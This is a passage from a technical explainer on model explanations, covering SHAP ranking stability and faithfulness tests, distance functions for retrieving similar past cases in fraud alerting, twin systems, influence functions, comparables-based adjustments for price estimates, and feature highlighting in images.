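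Replacing the background data with a few typical cases made the runs agree much better, but on the credit dataset the top three features then often differed from those computed with the full training data. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the explanation several times and reporting how much the results vary. The same variation between runs affects any search for past cases that compares SHAP values.

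Finally, a ranking doesn't depend on outcomes, so the attributions would still be 0.30 and 0.25 even if nine out of ten large transfers to new payees had turned out to be legitimate.

### Checking a ranking

*Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models* (Islam, Weber and colleagues) cites a review in which 81% of works that described a machine-learning application as explainable did not measure the quality of the explanation.

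To check whether a ranking is stable, a builder retrains the model several times and compares the top features. Balfaqih and Arief did this with 20 versions of each freight model, ranking features by the average size of their SHAP values over 100 shipments. They measured the overlap between two top-five lists as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. Four shared features give 0.67, and three give 0.43. The average overlap was 0.80 and 0.76 for two kinds of tree model, but only 0.38 for a small neural network.

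Different kinds of model agreed even less, with an average overlap of 0.44, although their accuracies were within four percentage points of each other. Correlations between the complete rankings were much higher, at 0.83 to 0.98, because most of the 47 features had little importance in every model. A builder should therefore check agreement on the features that users will see.

Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, obtained far steadier rankings with a tree model that predicts whether a student will answer the next exercise correctly. On two datasets from the same tutoring platform, the correlations between complete rankings were at least 0.989 across different splits of the students, random seeds and two versions of SHAP. The top three features never changed. Several of the 13 features were strongly correlated, but this result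 is compatible with that of Caraker and colleagues because the leading features differed clearly in importance. On the larger dataset, the first feature had an average attribution of 0.594 and the second 0.322, with standard deviations below 0.01.

Padi and colleagues tested the stability of rankings for the whole model but not for individual students. Caraker and colleagues show that, under an independence assumption, rankings for single cases are on average at least as unstable as those for the whole model. A fraud team should therefore repeat the stability test on individual alerts.

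A stable ranking can still be wrong about the model, so the builder also needs to check whether it is faithful. One test removes the top features, retrains the model and measures how much worse it predicts. Padi and colleagues used this test to compare SHAP with random removal and two simpler rankings, split gain and permutation importance. Split gain measures how much a feature improves the trees' fit during training, and permutation importance measures how much shuffling the feature's values reduces performance. The results below are AUC values, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

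| Features removed before retraining | Larger dataset | Smaller dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.777 | 0.786 |
| Five at random | 0.750 | 0.762 |
| Top five by SHAP | 0.647 | 0.693 |
| Top five by split gain | 0.647 | 0.693 |
| Top five by permutation importance | 0.668 | 0.705 |

SHAP clearly identified features that mattered, but so did the simpler methods. With seven features removed from the larger dataset, permutation importance did better than SHAP (0.586 against 0.632, where lower is better). The removal test also uncovered a bug in an early version of the data, which had leaked the correct answers into a feature for the difficulty of each skill. That feature accounted for about 36% of total SHAP importance, and the ranking failed the test until the researchers fixed the leak.

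A drawback of retraining is that it tests a new model. If income and the debt ratio carry the same information, removing income may hardly hurt the retrained model even though the deployed model relied on it heavily. Earlier work with this test reported that many popular attribution methods did no better than random, but *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) attributes those poor scores mainly to an unrealistic assumption built into the test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, adds that retraining doesn't directly assess the explanation of a specific case.

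For a specific case, it makes more sense to leave the model unchanged and replace the values of the top features. When Balfaqih and Arief replaced the top five features with their averages, the predicted probability moved by 18.3 percentage points for SHAP's ranking, 16.3 for LIME's and 4.7 for random features. The average of a yes-or-no feature, such as 0.12 for "bound for Nigeria", is a value no real shipment has. When the researchers instead used values drawn from real shipments, they got similar results of 19.3, 17.9 and 5.9 points. Drawn values can still create impossible combinations, such as a shipment with two destinations.

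Replacing values is the better way to check whether a ranking describes the deployed model, while retraining is better for finding out whether a feature holds information that the other features lack.

### Putting a ranking into words

Many users will see a sentence instead of a list of numbers. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) generated such sentences from SHAP values with a simple template. The template states the prediction, then the features that support it, ordered by the size of their contribution, and finally those that count against it. Numerical values come with a comparison, such as "above average". This comparison should use the same reference point as the ranking. If the ranking compares a transfer with other large transfers, "above average" has to mean above the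 average of those transfers.

This order works well when the opposing features are minor. If the largest attribution counts against the prediction, it should come first, because a hurried reader may miss it at the end, where the template puts it.

Rossberg and colleagues used five features to keep the sentences short, but they didn't compare different numbers of features. According to the American guidance on credit refusals, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A fixed limit can also fall between two nearly equal features, so that chance decides which one the reader sees. A better rule is to stop where the attributions become small. In the €9,400 alert, the amount and the new payee account for 0.74 of the total rise of 0.79, so a sentence that names only those two leaves out little.

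Readers also have to know what the features mean. A pilot study in *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) revealed several problems with wording. The software split each category into yes-or-no features, which led to phrases like "their contract category is not Month-to-month" when the reader needed to know which contract the customer had. Other sentences contained unexplained medical abbreviations such as ALT and GTP, or gave a customer's tenure as 6487.79 without a unit. Developers can fix most of these problems by merging the split categories and adding full names and units.

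Some features are hard to understand even with a good label. Rossberg and colleagues asked people to rate how well they understood each feature, then trained a model on the five most understandable of the eight or nine most informative features. Its accuracy was almost the same as that of a model trained on the five most informative. Training a model on features people understand is more honest than training it on an obscure feature and omitting that feature from the explanation.

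The benefit to readers is less certain. Sixty people compared explanations in pairs and chose the one they understood better. They picked the version with more understandable features in 185 of 300 comparisons about phone customers and 200 of 300 about smokers. But when 59 others rated the explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50, the averages differed by only 1.03 and 0.08 points, and neither difference was significant. Both tests measured only whether people felt they understood the explanations.

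Words can also show how the features interact, which the numbers don't show. For the simple fraud model, the explanation could read: "This transfer scored 0.60 because it is both large and to a new payee. A large transfer to a known payee would have scored 0.15, and a small one to a new payee 0.10."

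## Finding the past cases to show

A bank may have millions of past payments on record, and an analyst has time to look at perhaps ten of them. Finding those ten takes four steps:

1. Build a case base in which every payment has its feature values, the model's output and a verified outcome label.
2. Choose a distance function.
3. Retrieve the k payments at the smallest distance from the present one.
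4. Check whether the retrieved payments are close enough to be worth showing.

The choice of distance function matters most, because the same alert can have quite different nearest neighbours under two reasonable definitions of "similar".

### Four distance functions

Weerts and colleagues compare four distance functions, all of them versions of the weighted Euclidean distance between two lists of numbers, a and b:

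d(a, b) = √( Σⱼ wⱼ (aⱼ − bⱼ)² )

For each feature j, the formula squares the difference between the two numbers and multiplies the result by a weight wⱼ. The four functions differ in the numbers they compare and in the weights.

| Distance function | Numbers compared | Weight of each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Feature values | Feature values | 1 |
| SHAP values | SHAP values | 1 |
| Globally weighted | Feature values | Its average absolute SHAP value over the whole dataset |
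| Locally weighted | Feature values | Its absolute SHAP value in the present case |

The simple fraud model from the worked examples of LIME and SHAP shows how much the choice matters. Its score depends on the amount and the payee, but not on the hour or the weekday. Each feature is scaled from 0 to 1. The alert is (1, 1, 0.9, 0.9), a large transfer to a new payee, late in the day and late in the week. The case base contains two payments that might explain it. P = (1, 1, 0.1, 0.1) was also a large transfer to a new payee, but early in the day and early in the week. Q = (1, 0, 0.9, 0.9) was a large transfer to a known payee, at the same hour and on the same weekday as the alert.

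Q is closer to the alert by feature values. It differs only in the payee, so its distance is 1.00. P differs by 0.8 in both the hour and the weekday, which gives √(0.8² + 0.8²) = 1.13. But the model treated Q quite differently, scoring it 0.15 compared with 0.60 for the alert.

P is closer to the alert when distance is measured between SHAP values. The alert and P both have the values (0.30, 0.25, 0, 0), so the distance between them is 0. Q has (0.10, 0, 0, 0), so its distance from the alert is √(0.20² + 0.25²) = 0.32. P is also closer under both weighted functions, because they give the hour and the weekday no weight. With local weights, for instance, P is at a distance of 0 and Q is at √0.25 = 0.50.

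P turned out to be legitimate. Its feature ranking would have exactly the same numbers as the alert's, so the analyst could not have learned from any ranking that the same pattern had already caused a false alarm.

Payments with identical SHAP values have identical scores, because the values and the base value add up to the score. A search by SHAP values therefore finds payments that the model scored alike for the same reasons. Their outcome labels show how often the model was right, which is very close to what the analyst wants to know. But the search leaves out any feature the model doesn't use, such as the hour in this example. If fraud is more common late in the evening, P is weaker evidence than it seems, because it took place early in the day. Only the search by feature values takes the hour into account.

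Two cases can also have matching SHAP values when they look very different. If a model treats all transfers above €5,000 the same, the SHAP distance between a transfer of €200,000 and one of €9,400 may be 0, and an analyst may well dismiss the comparison. The weighted functions avoid this by comparing the amounts themselves.

Local weights can also make two cases look alike when the model scores them very differently. A small transfer to a new payee scores 0.10 in the simple model, with a SHAP value of 0 for the amount and 0.05 for the payee. Because the amount gets no weight, a large transfer to a new payee is at distance 0 from the small one, although the model scores it at 0.60. Nugent and Cunningham's method, which weights features by the slope of a local linear model, would have a similar problem. In their example, blood alcohol rises after a person stops drinking, peaks and then falls.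 The slope is almost flat near the peak, so the time since the person stopped drinking would get almost no weight in the search.

### Preparing the features

All these calculations assume the features are on comparable scales. In raw units, a difference of €500 in the amount would far outweigh a difference of 12 hours in the time. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026), on a tool for explaining transaction scores, standardises each feature using statistics from the training data. It compares transactions on all the model's input features, but leaves out identifiers, outcome labels, model outputs and anything recorded after scoring.

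That tool also measures distance without SHAP values. It finds the ten nearest past transactions whose scores differ from the current transaction's score by at least 0.2, then explains the difference. Searching by SHAP values would be a poor way to find such pairs because it favours transactions with similar scores. The paper also cautions that two transactions with similar inputs may differ in ways that matter to the business.

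Similarity between categories needs its own rule. In *KLEOR*, a study of which past cases make convincing explanations, Cummins and Bridge (2006) treat two categories as fully similar if they match and completely different otherwise. They point out that this wastes information when the categories have an order. For example, their data on drinkers record the last meal as none, snack, lunch or full meal. A better measure would make "none" and "snack" two-thirds similar, and "none" and "lunch" one-third similar. Times of day also need their own rule, because 23:30 and 00:30 are an hour apart but lie at opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 24.

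### Simulated and real analysts

Weerts and colleagues simulated analysts who judge alerts only by the retrieved cases, to find out which distance function helps most. They split each dataset into training data, test data and "production" data, which stood for cases that arrive after the model goes live. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the training data. The training and test data formed the case base, and every production case that the model flagged became an alert.

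The simulated analyst's confidence that an alert is genuine is the share of genuine positives among the k neighbours, with closer neighbours counting for more:

c = Σⱼ (yⱼ / dⱼ) / Σⱼ (1 / dⱼ)

Here dⱼ is the distance to neighbour j, and yⱼ is 1 if that neighbour was a genuine positive and 0 if it wasn't. Suppose an alert's three neighbours are a legitimate payment at distance 0.1 and two frauds at distances 0.2 and 0.4. Their weights are 10, 5 and 2.5, so the confidence is 7.5 / 17.5 = 0.43. An analyst who ignored the distances would calculate it as 0.67.

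Weerts and colleagues then sorted the alerts by this confidence and, separately, by the model's own score. They compared the two rankings by mean average precision, which is higher when the genuine positives are nearer the top. They used three public datasets (Adult, Phoneme and Churn) and real fraud data from the bank, and varied k from 1 to 500.

On the Churn, Phoneme and fraud data, the simulated analyst mostly sorted the alerts better than the model's score did. On the Adult data, the analyst did worse than the model on average and beat it only within a narrow range of k. Distances based on SHAP values found the best cases on every dataset except Churn, where feature values and local weights worked better. The simulated analyst always did worst when it ignored the distances, so a tool should show how close each past case is to the current one.

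The number of cases mattered a great deal. On the Phoneme and fraud data, the analyst typically needed about 20 neighbours to beat the model's score. Sampling error explains much of this. If half of all payments like the present one are fraudulent, the share of frauds among k independent neighbours has a standard error of √(0.25 / k), which is 0.16 for ten neighbours, 0.11 for twenty and 0.05 for a hundred. One neighbour can only give a share of 0 or 1. Beyond some point, though, extra neighbours are too different from the present case to help. Weerts and colleagues suggest running the same simulation on new problems to choose the range of k to offer. An analyst can't read twenty payments for every alert, but the software can count the outcomes of twenty and show three or four in full.

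The simulation measures how much information the neighbours hold, but real analysts might use that information badly or already know most of it. It also compares the neighbours with the model's score, whereas a real analyst would see both. The next step was a usability test with four fraud analysts at Rabobank, the Dutch bank. Each worked alone, thinking aloud, with a dashboard that showed the model's score, a bar chart of SHAP values, and a scatter plot of the neighbours with a slider for k. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the tool 5.64 on average for usefulness and 5.96 for ease of use.

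Four people's opinions of a dashboard that also included a feature ranking are weak evidence about the past cases alone, and no evidence about whether decisions improved. The analysts' comments are more useful. The plot largely confirmed their existing intuitions about which fraud rules to trust, so Weerts and colleagues expect it to help most with alerts for which an analyst has no intuition yet. Analysts would often lack such intuitions after a bank retrains its model.

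### Checking the retrieved cases

A search always returns k cases, even if none is similar to the new one. It therefore makes sense to compare the distance to the nearest neighbour with the usual distance between neighbours in the case base. If the nearest neighbour is farther away than it is for, say, 95% of past payments, the tool should report that it has found nothing similar. It also makes sense to check for near-copies, because ten monthly transfers from one customer to the same landlord are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

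Relying on the single nearest case can lead to bad decisions. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a system that passes difficult transactions to an AI agent, which looks at the transaction's details, the model's score with its SHAP values, the network of connected accounts and the distances to known cases. One fraudulent transaction had a score of 0.677, and its two largest SHAP values both pointed towards fraud, but the agent cleared it because the nearest legitimate case was at a distance of 0.014 and the nearest fraud at 0.072. In 60 investigations the agent went against the model's prediction eight times, each time clearing a transaction with a score above 0.5 and citing a closer legitimate case.

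Comparing the nearest case of each kind is especially misleading when one kind is much more common. If legitimate payments outnumber frauds by 100 to 1 and both are spread evenly over the same two features, the nearest legitimate payment will on average be ten times closer than the nearest fraud. This gap comes only from the difference in numbers, so it is not evidence that the new payment is legitimate. It is better to count the frauds among the k neighbours and compare their share with the share in the whole case base. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, three frauds among twenty neighbours is 150 times the usual rate, even though it may look reassuring.

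The outcomes of whole groups of cases can also help. Weerts and colleagues grouped payments by their SHAP values and found that a few clusters covered the data well, and that the model performed worse on some subsets of the payments than on others. An analyst has reason to be more suspicious of a new alert that falls into one of these weaker subsets, even before looking at any past cases.

### Neural networks and twin systems

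A photograph consists of pixels rather than features like amount or payee, and two pictures of the same thing can differ in almost every pixel. Software that explains an image model therefore usually compares images by their activations, the numbers that a hidden layer of the network computes from each image. Hanawa and colleagues found cases of the predicted class far more often by comparing activations than by comparing raw inputs, which supports this choice.

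Activations include information that the network has computed but hardly uses for the prediction at hand. One can remove much of it by multiplying each activation by the weight that connects it to the predicted class, which gives that activation's contribution. Take a layer with only two activations, whose connection weights are 0.9 and 0.1:

| Image | Activations | Contributions | Distance by activations | Distance by contributions |
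|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present image | (3, 1) | (2.7, 0.1) | | |
| Past image A | (3, 5) | (2.7, 0.5) | 4 | 0.4 |
| Past image B | (1, 1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 2 | 1.8 |

B is closer by activations, but A is closer by contributions because it matches the present image exactly on the activation that matters for this class. Comparing contributions instead of activations is the same idea as comparing SHAP values instead of feature values.

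Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, developed this into a general method. A twin system pairs a neural network with a nearest-neighbour search over the same data. The network makes the prediction, and the search uses feature weights or contributions from the network to find a past case that explains it. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, give the example of a farmer whose network predicts a grass yield of 23 tons for the coming week. When the farmer asks why, the system shows week 12 from two years earlier, when the weather and fertiliser use were similar and the yield was 22.5 tons.

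To test how well the search reflects the network, Kenny and Keane let the retrieved cases make a prediction of their own and counted how often it agreed with the network's. These are the averages over seven datasets of ordinary tables:

| Weights used in the search | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 0.911 |
| One set of weights for all cases (two methods) | 0.944 and 0.949 |
| Coefficients of a local linear model, as in Nugent and Cunningham | 0.933 |
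| Contributions (three methods) | 0.979 to 0.990 |

On images, plain activations reached an average agreement of 0.849, and contributions reached 0.996. The gap was widest with the most complex network, where activations reached 0.705 and contributions 0.984.

High agreement shows that the search follows the network closely, but not that the retrieved cases help anyone. Contributions are also bound to do well on this test because they depend on the class the network predicted, so the nearest neighbours nearly always have the same predicted class.

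To get a clean comparison, Kenny and Keane removed every training case that the network had misclassified. When they left those cases in, agreement fell, but the ranking of the methods barely changed. Builders should keep the misclassified cases. In the fraud tool, removing them would delete P and every other known false alarm, and make it look to the analyst as if the model had never been wrong.

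The method needs a moderate amount of computing. The system calculates the contributions for past cases once, which on a 2.9 GHz laptop took about 40 seconds for 67,557 cases with 126 features and nearly two hours for 60,000 images with 1,000 activations each. After that, preparing a new case took under 30 seconds and the search under 0.05 seconds. SHAP values for a model that isn't a neural network can take far more computing. At the 10,000 model runs per case that Balfaqih and Arief needed, a case base of a million payments would take ten billion runs. The builder would need a smaller case base or a faster method such as TreeSHAP, and would have to repeat the calculation whenever the bank retrained the model.

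### The closest case, a borderline case or a typical one

Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004), in *Explanation oriented retrieval*, argue that a case lying between the present one and the decision boundary is more convincing than the nearest neighbour. Cummins and Bridge give the example of a friend telling you that you are too drunk to drive. She could mention somebody of your weight who drank as much as you and was over the limit, but it would be more persuasive to mention somebody who drank less than you and was still over the limit. *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning* calls this an a fortiori argument: if the conclusion holds in the weaker case, it holds all the more in the stronger one. For the fraud alert, the borderline case might be a fraudulent transfer of €6,000 to a new payee.

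Doyle and colleagues' system needed an expert to specify how useful each difference would be in an explanation, for every feature and every class. In an experiment that Cummins and Bridge recount, an expert preferred the system's borderline case to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the present case.

Cummins and Bridge removed the need for hand-written rules. In its simplest version, their software finds the closest past case on the other side of the boundary. Then, from the cases with the predicted class, it picks the one most similar to that case. They tested it on data about 127 people in Dublin pubs whose breath alcohol was measured one evening in 2005. Thirty staff and students from their own department saw pairs of explanations and chose the more convincing. The simplest version beat the expert-written one by 27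 votes to 2, with one person undecided.

That comparison covered only methods for finding a borderline case, so it is evidence about how to find one. Cummins and Bridge cite only the single expert's nine choices as evidence on whether borderline cases are better than nearest neighbours. In a later study on hospital admission and discharge, Doyle, Cunningham and Walsh asked 14 experts whether the nearest neighbour or the case chosen by the system better explained the decision. Gates and Leake describe this study in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities* but don't give the answer. Few researchers in this field have tested their explanations on people. Of the sixteen projects that Gates and Leake reviewed, five had user studies, one of which relied on two experts.

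A more serious problem is that Cummins and Bridge showed people only correct predictions and asked which case convinced them more. A method that makes correct predictions more convincing will probably do the same for wrong ones. Their method also picks its cases from the predicted class, so it would never show a false alarm like P. They add that cases near the boundary are more likely than others to have a wrong outcome label.

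The a fortiori argument also needs features whose values can be ordered by how strongly they support the outcome. Transfer size may work this way for fraud, but day of the week doesn't. The builder also has to decide which boundary to use. Cummins and Bridge's system predicts directly from the past cases, so their outcome labels determine the boundary. A separate fraud model has its own boundary, the alert threshold, so a past payment that scored just above it is borderline for the model even if an investigator found the fraud obvious.

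Nearest neighbours can make mistakes look convincing too. Kenny and Keane's network misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the search returned three zeros that looked rather like sixes as the explanation. These examples help a developer understand the mistake, but somebody who couldn't read the digits would see three similar pictures labelled 0 and might well accept the answer.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, studied that situation with digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Instead of the nearest images, their method shows typical members of the predicted class. It works as follows:

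1. Use LIME to find the patches of each training image that matter most to the network.
2. For each digit, keep the patches that recur across many images and matter for the class as a whole.
3. Build a prototype of the digit by taking the median of every pixel over all its training images.
4. Show the three training images that differ least from the prototype within the important patches.

The only information the formula uses about the present image is its predicted class, so the method in effect shows class prototypes rather than similar cases. On average, the images it chose were further from the present image than the nearest neighbours were (6.87 against 4.92), but closer to the prototype (4.14 against 5.55). When the network misreads a digit, the typical examples look different from it, so a reader can spot the mismatch without knowing the script.

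Ninety-eight English speakers judged 36 of the network's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw three typical images with each answer, and the other saw three nearest neighbours found by a twin system.

| Measure | Typical images | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong answers (1 to 5, lower is better) | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Rating of correct answers (1 to 5, higher is better) | 4.33 | 4.35 |
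| Share of answers judged correctly | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Seconds per answer | 12.9 | 15.7 |

Typical images made people more sceptical of wrong answers without making them doubt correct ones. The two groups didn't differ significantly in trust in the system, satisfaction or how helpful they found the explanations, so asking users which format they liked wouldn't have revealed the benefit.

Accuracy improved by five percentage points, on one dataset of clean, centred digits. The study had no group without explanations, so it shows that typical images work better than nearest neighbours, but not how much either helps. The result probably carries over to other tasks where people can see whether a case belongs to a class once they know what the class looks like. But nobody can see from a payment's features whether the customer really hired a roofer, and experienced fraud analysts already know what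 typical fraud looks like, so they have more use for the nearest cases by SHAP values, including those that contradict the model.

### Similar cases and influential ones

A different way to choose past cases is to ask which training cases affected the model's answer most. Retraining the model without each case in turn would take far too long, so researchers estimate the effect with an influence function:

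influence of z on x = −g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is a training case and x is the present one. The gradient g(z) lists how much the model's error on z would change if each internal parameter rose slightly. Training on z moves the parameters in the opposite direction. H describes how steeply the total error on the training data rises as the parameters move from their present values, so multiplying by H⁻¹ reduces parameter changes that would harm the model's fit to other cases. Multiplying by g(x) converts the parameter change into a change in the error on x. A negative result means that giving z more weight in training would have reduced that error.

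The formula shows why the most influential case can be an outlier that looks nothing like x. Suppose we leave out H, and the model has two parameters with g(x) = (1, 0). A similar payment that the model already fits well might have the gradient (0.1, 0) and an influence of −0.1. An odd payment that it fits badly might have the gradient (2, 5) and an influence of −2, which is twenty times as large, even though most of its gradient is in the second parameter, where g(x) is zero. Training on a contrasting case can also reduce the error. For example, a legitimate transfer to a known payee may have helped the model learn how much a new payee matters.

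Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, studied how to choose a handful of training examples to explain a language model's output. They used three models with between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, 86,600 training examples and 1,000 outputs to explain. Their score measures how well a weighted average of the chosen examples' gradients reproduces the gradient of the output. It is in decibels, and 0 means that the examples do no better than a gradient of zero. These are the results for ten examples, with influence estimated by a method called DataInf:

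| How the ten examples were chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| Most influential | −22.9 dB |
| At random | −2.6 dB |
| Least influential | −0.1 dB |
| Most words in common with the present text | 22.2 dB |
| Words in common, while avoiding repetition | 30.0 dB |

At −22.9 decibels, the squared error is nearly 200 times what a gradient of zero would give. Part of this comes from how the score works, since the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the average can't shrink a set of very large gradients to the right size. Examples with tiny gradients score close to 0 however irrelevant they are, which probably explains the result for the least influential ones. Neither effect explains why examples with many words in common did so well.

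As a check, Schoenegger and Roth trained the models for one more step on the chosen examples. Among selections with a score above 0, higher scores went with larger increases in the probability of the original output (a correlation of 0.58). Across all selections, the correlation was only 0.09.

The LoRIF experiment seems to suggest the opposite, since passages chosen by influence affected the answer more than passages chosen by similarity. But it used a larger model and a different estimate of influence. Schoenegger and Roth estimated influence only from the small set of extra parameters they had added for fine-tuning. Influence estimates may work well in one setup and badly in another, so builders have to test them on their own model.

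Schoenegger and Roth did not test whether any of these selections helps a reader. For a developer who wants to show training text beside a language model's answer, matching words takes little computation and, on this evidence, is a better start than taking the most influential examples. The interface should label the results "similar training text" and not claim that they influenced the answer.

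## Showing how a past case differs from the present one

Even the nearest neighbour differs from the present case, and the user has to decide whether the difference matters. Suppose the March payment, which was €500 smaller than today's transfer, also left the account an hour earlier in the evening. An analyst who sees only the two sets of values has to guess whether these differences weaken the comparison. Software can help by showing the past case together with the features that separate it from the present one or connect the two.

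### Adjusting the past case

Property appraisers routinely make such comparisons. To value a house, they find recent sales of similar houses, called comparables, and adjust each sale price for the differences. If a comparable has one fewer bathroom than the house being valued, they add the value of a bathroom to its price. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure to explain a model's predictions, and takes the size of each adjustment from the model.

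A simple way to get the adjustments is to fit a linear model around the comparable, as LIME does, and multiply each coefficient by the difference in that feature. This works badly when the comparable is far from the subject and the model's predictions don't change at a steady rate. Suppose a model adds $100 per square foot up to 2,000 square feet and $40 per square foot after that. For a comparable of 1,500 square feet and a subject of 3,000, the linear method adds 1,500 × $100 = $150,000, while the model would add only 500 × $100 + 1,000 × $40 = $90,000.

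Zhang and colleagues instead trace a path from the comparable to the subject through a series of hypothetical houses, each one step closer to the subject. The trace consists of straight segments that bend roughly where the model's predictions do. To choose it, the software minimises

L = λ_F L_F + λ_S L_S + λ_D L_D + λ_M L_M + λ_E L_E

L_F measures the gap between the trace and the model's predictions. The other four terms penalise traces that are hard to read. L_S grows with the amount of change between neighbouring steps, L_D with the number of times the same feature changes, L_M with reversals of direction, and L_E with differences in the size of the price steps. Each λ sets the weight of one term. In tests on house prices, raising the weight of any of these four terms made the trace less faithful.

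One of their examples is a small, old house with 910 square feet of living area, which the software compares with two past sales:

| | Comparable 1 | Comparable 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $600K | $710K |
| Living area | −$76.8K (from 1,180 sq ft) | −$98.7K (from 1,400 sq ft) |
| Condition | +$2.8K (from 3 to 4) | No difference |
| Bathrooms | No difference | +$3.1K (from 1 to 1½) |
| Distance to downtown | +$44.8K (from 2.39 to 2.34 miles) | +$47.9K (from 2.45 to 2.34 miles) |
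| Adjusted price, after rounding | $570.7K | $662.3K |
| Weight, by similarity | 46% | 54% |

The estimate for the subject is 0.46 × $570.7K + 0.54 × $662.3K = $620.2K.

The model's own prediction was $504.6K, which is $115.6K lower. About $64K of this gap is useful information, because the trace starts from actual sale prices and the model had underestimated both, predicting $554.4K and $630K. The other $51K or so is error in the trace. According to the model, the subject is worth $49.8K less than Comparable 1 and $125.4K less than Comparable 2, but the adjustments take off only $29.3K and $47.7K. If they had matched the model exactly, the estimate would have been $568.8K.

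A builder can avoid that error by running the model on each hypothetical house and showing how much its prediction changes. These changes always add up to the difference between its predictions for the two real houses.

The adjustment for distance also looks odd. Moving Comparable 1 0.05 miles (about 80 metres) closer to downtown adds $44.8K to its price. The model may have learned an abrupt jump at that distance, or the trace may have put the change in the wrong place. Either way, someone who knows the area can see that the number is implausible, which they couldn't do if the screen showed only the two houses and their prices.

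The size of each step depends on the order in which the features change, so an interface should use the same order for every comparable. A trace resembles SHAP with the past case as the only reference point, except that it follows a single order instead of averaging over all possible orders.

### Do adjustments help people estimate?

Zhang and colleagues tested the format with 330 online participants, who estimated either house prices or salaries. Everyone saw the model's prediction and between one and four comparables, with their actual values. One group saw the comparables without adjustments. The others also saw either a linear regression fitted to the comparables, linear adjustments or traced adjustments. For each case, participants gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the true value, and the researchers took its midpoint as the participant's estimate.

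People given traced adjustments made smaller errors than the other groups (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = 0.0008). Neither the regression nor the linear adjustments measurably improved on plain comparables. Errors fell when people saw two comparables instead of one (p < 0.0001), but rose when they saw four instead of three (p = 0.0014).

Two or three comparables is far fewer than the roughly 20 neighbours that the simulated fraud analyst in Weerts and colleagues' study typically needed on two datasets. This is probably because a sale price carries more information than a yes-or-no label, and because the participants had to read a column of features for every comparable, while the simulated analyst only counted outcomes.

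The study doesn't establish that people understood the model better. In computer tests, traced adjustments also produced more accurate estimates than the other methods, so participants could have improved by copying the estimate on the screen, and some probably did. In an earlier study with 25 students, one participant who was using linear adjustments checked that they went in a sensible direction and then followed the final price. Another, who had traced adjustments, stopped opening the individual steps once a few practice cases had convinced him. The study had no group that saw only the final estimate, which would have shown how much the adjustments themselves contribute. It also had no group that saw a feature ranking without comparables, so we can't tell from it which kind of explanation works better.

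Plain comparables already helped some students correct the model. When the model had priced every comparable too low, one student raised their own estimate above the model's prediction. This is a sensible use of past outcomes, and it would have worked for the house in the table if the model was wrong about that house in the same direction as its comparables. When the model had priced some comparables too high and others too low, students found the errors much harder to use.

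Five property professionals, with three to seven years of experience in valuation, also looked at the traces. They liked changing one feature at a time, which matches how they work. One distrusted the hypothetical houses because they have no market price, and thought adjusting from one to the next could add uncertainty. Another welcomed them as extra reference points, since good comparables are often scarce. The second reaction is more worrying because the model supplies the hypothetical houses' prices. An appraiser who treats such a house as another sale is using the model's output as evidence that the model is right. The interface should keep these houses visually separate from real ones.

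One professional took a large adjustment as a sign that the comparable wasn't similar enough. This suggests a useful check, but it should add up the sizes of the adjustments, ignoring their signs. For Comparable 1, the net change is only 5% of the sale price because the increases offset most of the decrease. When signs are ignored, the adjustments total $124.4K, or 21% of the sale price.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the method can also handle classification by adjusting the predicted probability. For the March payment, the trace might show that the extra €500 adds 0.01 to the fraud score and the later hour adds 0.02, which accounts for the whole rise from 0.78 to 0.81. The analyst would learn that the model gives the two payments similar scores. But the trace can't add 0.03 to the outcome label "legitimate", so it doesn't show whether the differences should change the analyst's conclusion.

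### Highlighting the parts that match

A photograph has no short list of features to adjust. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, instead draw a box around a part of the present image that mattered to the network, and another around the matching part of a past image. For the most common type of image network, the method works as follows:

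1. Calculate how much each region of the present image contributed to the predicted class, and select the region that contributed most.
2. Retrieve the 50 nearest neighbours from the training data.
3. In each neighbour, keep only the regions whose contribution is more than a fifth of the largest one in that image.
4. Find the remaining region whose activations are closest to those of the selected region, and show the neighbour that contains it.

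Step 3 prevents the software from highlighting a part of the past image that looks right but hardly affected the network. Because of step 4, the user sees the neighbour with the best matching part, which may not be the nearest image overall.

The boxes can show why a network made a mistake. In one example, the network labelled a zebra as a fence, and the matching parts were blue background and grass. A developer can infer that the network has learned to associate such scenery with fences. This would be much harder to notice from two whole pictures side by side.

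A box shows where two images match, but not in what respect. In Poché and colleagues' example of two red, round objects, boxes around both would not show whether the model had used the colour or the shape. The method also marks only similarities, so users have to look for the differences themselves.

Kenny and colleagues tested whether the boxes change people's judgements. They showed 163 people 24 images that a network had misclassified, mixed with eight it had classified correctly as attention checks. Every image came with a past image as the explanation, and each person saw boxes on half of the misclassified images. The researchers swapped which half had boxes so that they could compare the same images with and without boxes. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the label was correct.

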